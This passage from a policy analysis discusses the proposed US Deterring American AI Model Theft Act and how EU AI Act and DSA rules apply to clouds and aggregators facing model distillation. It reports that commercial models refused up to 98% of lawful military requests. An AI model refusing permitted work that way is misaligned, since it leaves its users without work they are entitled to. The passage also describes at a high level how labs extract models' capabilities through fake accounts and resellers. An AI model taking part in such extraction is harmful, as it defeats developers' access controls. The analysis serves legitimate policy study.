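The order would work best against companies that use their real names. A laboratory with thousands of accounts in other people's names would pass an ordinary check against the list. CNAS suggests that companies look more closely at new intermediaries that share staff, servers or payment channels with a designated one. That could expose some replacements, but cloud providers and developers already find such investigations difficult.

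### Private terms and public penalties

Supporters of H.R. 8283 see it as a way to reinforce chip controls. An advocacy group's endorsement, FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), argues that distillation lets Chinese laboratories get around those controls and that sanctions could outweigh the benefits of doing so. Hansen adds that slowing Chinese laboratories would give American ones more time to develop their models safely.

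Maldonado supports the bill but raises four objections to it in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The most fundamental is that the bill relies too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts. Maldonado argues that federal sanctions should not depend on these terms, because companies change them often and many of the things they forbid pose little or no risk to security.

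Suppose a Paris company trains its model on answers from an American model whose terms allow this, and the American company then changes its terms to forbid it. If the Paris company carries on, it is committing a model extraction attack, although the risk to national security has not changed. Developers also have a commercial reason to write broad terms, because the same ban that stops a Chinese laboratory can hold back an ordinary competitor.

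The bill has some protection against this. If a company breaches the terms without evading access controls or using false credentials, the breach counts only if the terms specifically forbid using the model's output to develop or train other models. The definition could hardly leave out the owner's wishes, because permission is what makes distillation legitimate. The president could decide not to sanction the Paris company, but Commerce would have to put it on the public list if the department's assessment identified it as an attacker.

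Maldonado would instead define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. This would exclude a laboratory that broke the terms openly under its own name, but the developer could identify that laboratory and close its account or sue it for breach of contract. The definition would still cover customers who use false names, against whom contracts are much less useful. Congress would have to word the definition carefully so that a laboratory could not escape it by knowingly buying accounts that a reseller had opened fraudulently.

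### Evidence, research and open models

Maldonado's second objection is that the public list would probably rely on AI companies' own disclosures, without independent verification. Even if secret intelligence supported those disclosures, a wrongly accused company could suffer serious harm without knowing the evidence against it. Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of its reasons for each listing.

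The bill requires an unclassified report to Congress, which Just Security considers useful for public accountability. But the report can have a classified annex, and Commerce could not publish a model owner's confidential information in the list without the owner's permission. The June text also has no procedure for a company to contest its listing. Published reasons help outsiders catch mistakes, such as the inconsistent dates in the September advisory's list of models DeepSeek allegedly distilled.

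A third concern is research. Maldonado wants explicit protection for academic work, security testing and open-source development. FDD Action replies that the bill already separates theft from legitimate research, because it exempts distillation that the owner has approved. But that exemption does not protect a foreign academic who, without permission, trains a small model on Claude's answers to test whether Anthropic's defences work. Developers may be least eager to approve such researchers.

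A broad academic exemption would also have risks, because universities sometimes work with companies, as Shanghai Jiao Tong University did with Meituan. Congress could limit the exemption to small experiments with published results, which would protect most tests of a developer's defences but not the bulk collection of answers for a commercial model.

Maldonado's last objection concerns the US government's own conduct. The Defense Department's 2026 AI strategy calls for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military work. Maldonado cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of relevant military requests. Such refusals could tempt the department to train models that don't refuse. Maldonado acknowledges that distilling a model the government has licensed is very different from using false accounts. The bill also could not penalise a US agency. But stating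 the difference clearly would help answer China's charge of a double standard.

Many Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and the bill does not forbid anyone to use these open models. But if the government imposed blocking sanctions on a laboratory, an American company that had built a product on its model might not know whether it could keep relying on the licence. Just Security recommends that the government issue general permissions and give companies time to adjust.

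Such permissions would protect American users, but published models also limit what the sanctions could achieve. Once a laboratory has trained a model on Claude's answers and published the weights, other laboratories can distil that model without sending Claude a request. Just Security accepts that penalties on particular companies cannot easily stop capabilities from spreading in this way.

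## How EU law divides duties along the AI supply chain

H.R. 8283 would give American cloud providers and aggregators few direct duties. The European Union already regulates companies at several points between a model and its users. Its AI Act of 2024 and Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 are meant to protect users and the public from unsafe products, illegal content and violations of their rights, whereas the US proposals are meant to protect developers and national security. Neither EU law requires cloud providers or aggregators to look for distillation, but both affect whether a government could introduce such a duty.

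### Models, systems and roles

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. Claude is a general-purpose AI model, while a chatbot or a recruitment tool built on Claude is an AI system. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, a provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A distributor is another company in the supply chain that makes a system available in the EU. A deployer uses a system for professional purposes.

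Anthropic is therefore the provider of Claude, and a bank whose staff use a Claude-based assistant is a deployer. A student who uses the same assistant at home is neither. A company commonly called a cloud provider is not automatically a "provider" in this sense.

The Act defines distributors and deployers only in relation to AI systems. The law firm Freshfields notes that the deployer's role does not cover the use of general-purpose models. A company that only passes on access to a model has no obvious role under the Act.

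### What developers must disclose

Under Article 53 of the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build systems on it enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists what this information must at least include, such as a general description of the model that covers the developer's acceptable use policy. The developer must also keep technical documentation for regulators, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

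The training summary requirement could affect laboratories that distil other companies' models. A Chinese laboratory that offers its own model in the EU is a provider and must publish a summary, even if it releases the weights under an open licence. Answers collected from Claude are training content, so the summary should cover them at least in general terms. A laboratory that used false accounts to collect the answers has a reason to leave them out, and the Commission would need other evidence to detect the omission.

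A company that adapts someone else's open model may avoid these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, the company would have to train it on about 6 trillion more to reach the threshold, so 20 billion tokens of Claude's answers would be far too few.

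Developers of the most capable models have further duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and adequate cybersecurity. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, link the cybersecurity duty to unauthorised access and model theft. Stealing Claude's weights would clearly be covered, but collecting its answers through an API might not be. The duty belongs to Anthropic, which would have to rely on its contract with Amazon to protect the copy of Claude on Bedrock.

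Since July 2026, companies that build on a model have been able to report its developer through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Anthropic cannot use the channel to complain that a cloud provider has ignored someone distilling Anthropic's models. The AI Act makes developers accountable to the companies that depend on them, but does not require those companies to help protect the developers' business.

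### When a reseller or adapter becomes a provider

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Under *Article 25*, a distributor, deployer or other company takes on the provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

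Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives an example of the last case. A company uses an API to send job descriptions and CVs to a general-purpose system and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't changed the underlying model. Schnurr considers it less clear whether a company becomes a provider when its staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves. If it did, many ordinary customers would become providers.

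Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. Its members include Apple and Microsoft, which both have an interest in how widely these duties apply.

The original provider of the general-purpose system then no longer has a provider's responsibilities for the new one, but it must supply documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access for testing. It has no such duty to cooperate if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

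Companies that supply models, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and help they will give its provider. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to model developers and penalise breaches. The final amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) added AI models to the supplies that need an agreement and introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

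None of Article 25 applies yet. The same amendments postponed it along with the other high-risk rules because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates.

| Rules | Start date | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | No delay |
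| Ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Delayed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Delayed from 2 August 2027 |

In June, Schnurr reported that the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain. Even when Article 25 takes effect, a reseller will not become the provider of a high-risk system by selling unchanged access to Claude, but it could become one by packaging Claude as a hiring tool.

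### Where Amazon and OpenRouter fit

In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model's first release in the EU through an API or cloud service as placing it on the market. In one of its examples, a developer uploads a model to another company's online repository, and the developer, not the repository's owner, is the provider. By analogy, Anthropic remains the provider of Claude on Amazon Bedrock, though the comparison is imperfect because a repository only distributes files, while Amazon runs the model and handles customers' prompts.

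| Activity | Likely role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Amazon sells access to Nova, its own model | Provider of a model |
| Amazon runs Claude under Anthropic's name | Probably none |
| OpenRouter forwards requests to a model's host | Probably none |
| A cloud or aggregator sells a finished chatbot | Provider or distributor of a system, depending partly on who developed it and whose name it carries |
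| A cloud or aggregator supplies part of a recruitment tool | Supplier that needs a written agreement, once Article 25 applies |

OpenRouter could have trouble meeting the duty in the last row. A business might build a recruitment tool on several models and let OpenRouter choose the host for each request. OpenRouter could explain how it routes requests, but it would depend on the models' developers for information about the models and on the hosts for information about how they run them.

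CERRE (2025) describes cloud and model platforms as "influential intermediaries that the Act barely contemplates". It argues that they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information, and that the Act should address the whole supply chain more fully. This criticism is reasonable, since the Act regulates a bank that uses a Claude-based assistant more clearly than the cloud provider that runs Claude for thousands of banks.

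The guidelines cover one kind of unauthorised distribution. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, but another company builds the model into a system and sells it there, that company becomes the model's provider. It would then owe regulators documentation that it probably couldn't obtain. The rule ensures that somebody is answerable to European users, whereas American proposals use a developer's country restrictions to identify people who evade them.

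The new ban on sexual deepfake systems comes closer to requiring surveillance of customers. A provider cannot offer a system that foreseeably makes such images unless it has reasonable safeguards, including ways to correct reported misuse. The amending regulation suggests abuse detection, usage restrictions and, where the provider keeps control through a platform, methods for tracking and reporting misuse that comply with privacy law. The Storm-2139 case showed that this kind of misuse does happen on hosted models. The ban protects the people in the images but does not similarly protect Anthropic against copying.

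### The hosting exemption

The DSA applies to intermediary services, which carry, temporarily store or host information that their customers supply. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for a customer's illegal content or activity that it does not know about. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access to it. The exemption does not stop a court from ordering the host to end an infringement.

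Article 16 requires hosts to let people report illegal content. The notice must explain why the content is illegal and where it is, usually with a web address. If the illegality is clear from the notice without a detailed legal examination, the host can no longer claim ignorance. Under Article 17, a host that removes content or suspends an account must generally tell the customer why.

The hosting rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA) fit companies that rent servers to transfer stations, the relays that resell access to AI models. If a relay in Frankfurt resells access through stolen keys, the model's developer can notify the hosting company, which may become liable if it ignores good evidence. The case would be weaker against a relay that shared a paid subscription. Sharing a subscription breaks Anthropic's terms, but a breach of contract does not by itself make the content illegal under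 the DSA.

Running a model is harder to classify. The DSA's recitals list cloud computing as an example of hosting, and Bedrock could qualify when it stores a customer's files. It is less clear that hosting covers Claude's answers, which the model generates, or prompts kept for 30 days of abuse checks, which the customer does not ask Amazon to store. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (2021), Cobbe and Singh argued that companies selling access to AI models were not protected from liability for customers' illegal use. They were writing about the DSA's predecessor, but the DSA kept the main exemptions largely unchanged.

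An aggregator looks more like a "mere conduit", the DSA's term for a service that carries information without storing it for long. A conduit loses its exemption from liability if it selects the receiver of a transmission or changes the information. OpenRouter normally selects the host, though the customer chooses the model. A court might treat OpenRouter's selection of the host as ordinary technical routing or as a choice of receiver.

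The 2026 amendments to the AI Act recognise that an AI system can itself qualify as a very large online platform or search engine. These are DSA categories for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A popular chatbot with web search may qualify, but the amendments do not settle the status of Bedrock, which answers private requests from businesses.

### Whether the EU could require scanning for distillation

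Article 8 of the DSA forbids governments from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor the information they carry or store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. A French law requiring Amazon to scan every prompt for distillation would therefore conflict with the DSA if Bedrock counts as an intermediary service. Otherwise, Amazon could not rely on Article 8. A company that cannot use the hosting exemption may therefore also lose its protection from compulsory scanning.

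The EU could pass a new law that made an exception to Article 8, but that law would still have to respect customers' rights to data protection and freedom of information, and the provider's freedom to run its business. The EU's Court of Justice relied on these rights in 2011, in Scarlet Extended v SABAM, when it rejected an order requiring an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for copyright infringement.

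A more specific order might be lawful. In a 2019 case against Facebook, the same court allowed national courts to order the removal of posts identical or equivalent to one already found illegal. A court could perhaps order a cloud provider to search for accounts linked to a named payment card or for an exact prompt template.

Companies may also investigate voluntarily. Under Article 7 of the DSA, an intermediary does not lose its liability exemption merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith. However, Amazon's checks also look for breaches of developers' terms, and Article 7 does not clearly protect searches for conduct that breaches a contract but no law. The checks may also give Amazon knowledge that it then has to act on.

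The duty to give reasons conflicts with the US agencies' advice to quietly weaken the answers given to suspected distillers. If a service counts as a host, deliberately giving a customer worse answers could be a restriction that the customer has a right to know about. Closing the account and explaining why would be legally safer.

### Responsibility and privacy in AI services

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) explain more broadly why these duties are hard to assign. Several companies jointly produce an AI service, but each can usually see only the companies near it in the chain. They call this limit the "accountability horizon", and argue that policymakers should examine the whole chain instead of looking for one company in control. On Bedrock, for example, Anthropic can often see only as far as Amazon, and Amazon only as far as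 a reseller's account. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adds that researchers have done relatively little to document these relationships in practice, so regulators have limited evidence about who depends on whom.

*Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* (Javadi and colleagues, 2021) proposes that companies running models look for "misuse indicators", patterns of use that justify further investigation. The paper develops a way to classify these indicators and uses examples to show that such analysis is feasible. Developers now use similar behavioural signals against distillers, but the 2021 paper addressed harmful or controversial applications, such as surveillance, rather than theft from the developer.

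Monitoring reduces privacy even if nobody reads the prompts. A hospital's requests reveal when its staff use a model and how much, and the prompts may contain information about patients who have never dealt with Amazon. Javadi and colleagues, who introduced the approach in a 2020 paper, acknowledged that monitoring raises legal as well as technical difficulties. One legal difficulty is deciding who is responsible for personal data. Cobbe and Singh argue that AI service companies are often joint controllers, meaning they share responsibility with their customers for decisions about that data. A cloud provider that analysed prompts for its own purposes, or for Anthropic's, would be harder to treat as a contractor that only follows the hospital's instructions.

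*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a law journal article, suggests dividing duties among developers, companies that adapt or build on models, and deployers according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The scheme has no separate categories for clouds and aggregators, but its principles still help in assigning duties to them. In a distillation campaign on Bedrock, Amazon controls the accounts and can compare them, while Anthropic benefits most from stopping the campaign and knows more about how distillers behave.

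These principles support a narrower duty than scanning every prompt. Anthropic could send Amazon specific evidence about a campaign, such as payment card details or the times of suspicious requests. Amazon would then have to check its own accounts, decide whether to act and give reasons to any customer it suspended, without sending Anthropic the prompts. This would adapt the DSA's notice system to accounts instead of web pages. It would require new law, because current EU law does not treat a breach of Anthropic's terms as illegal content. European legislators would also have to decide that an American developer's commercial interests deserved this protection.
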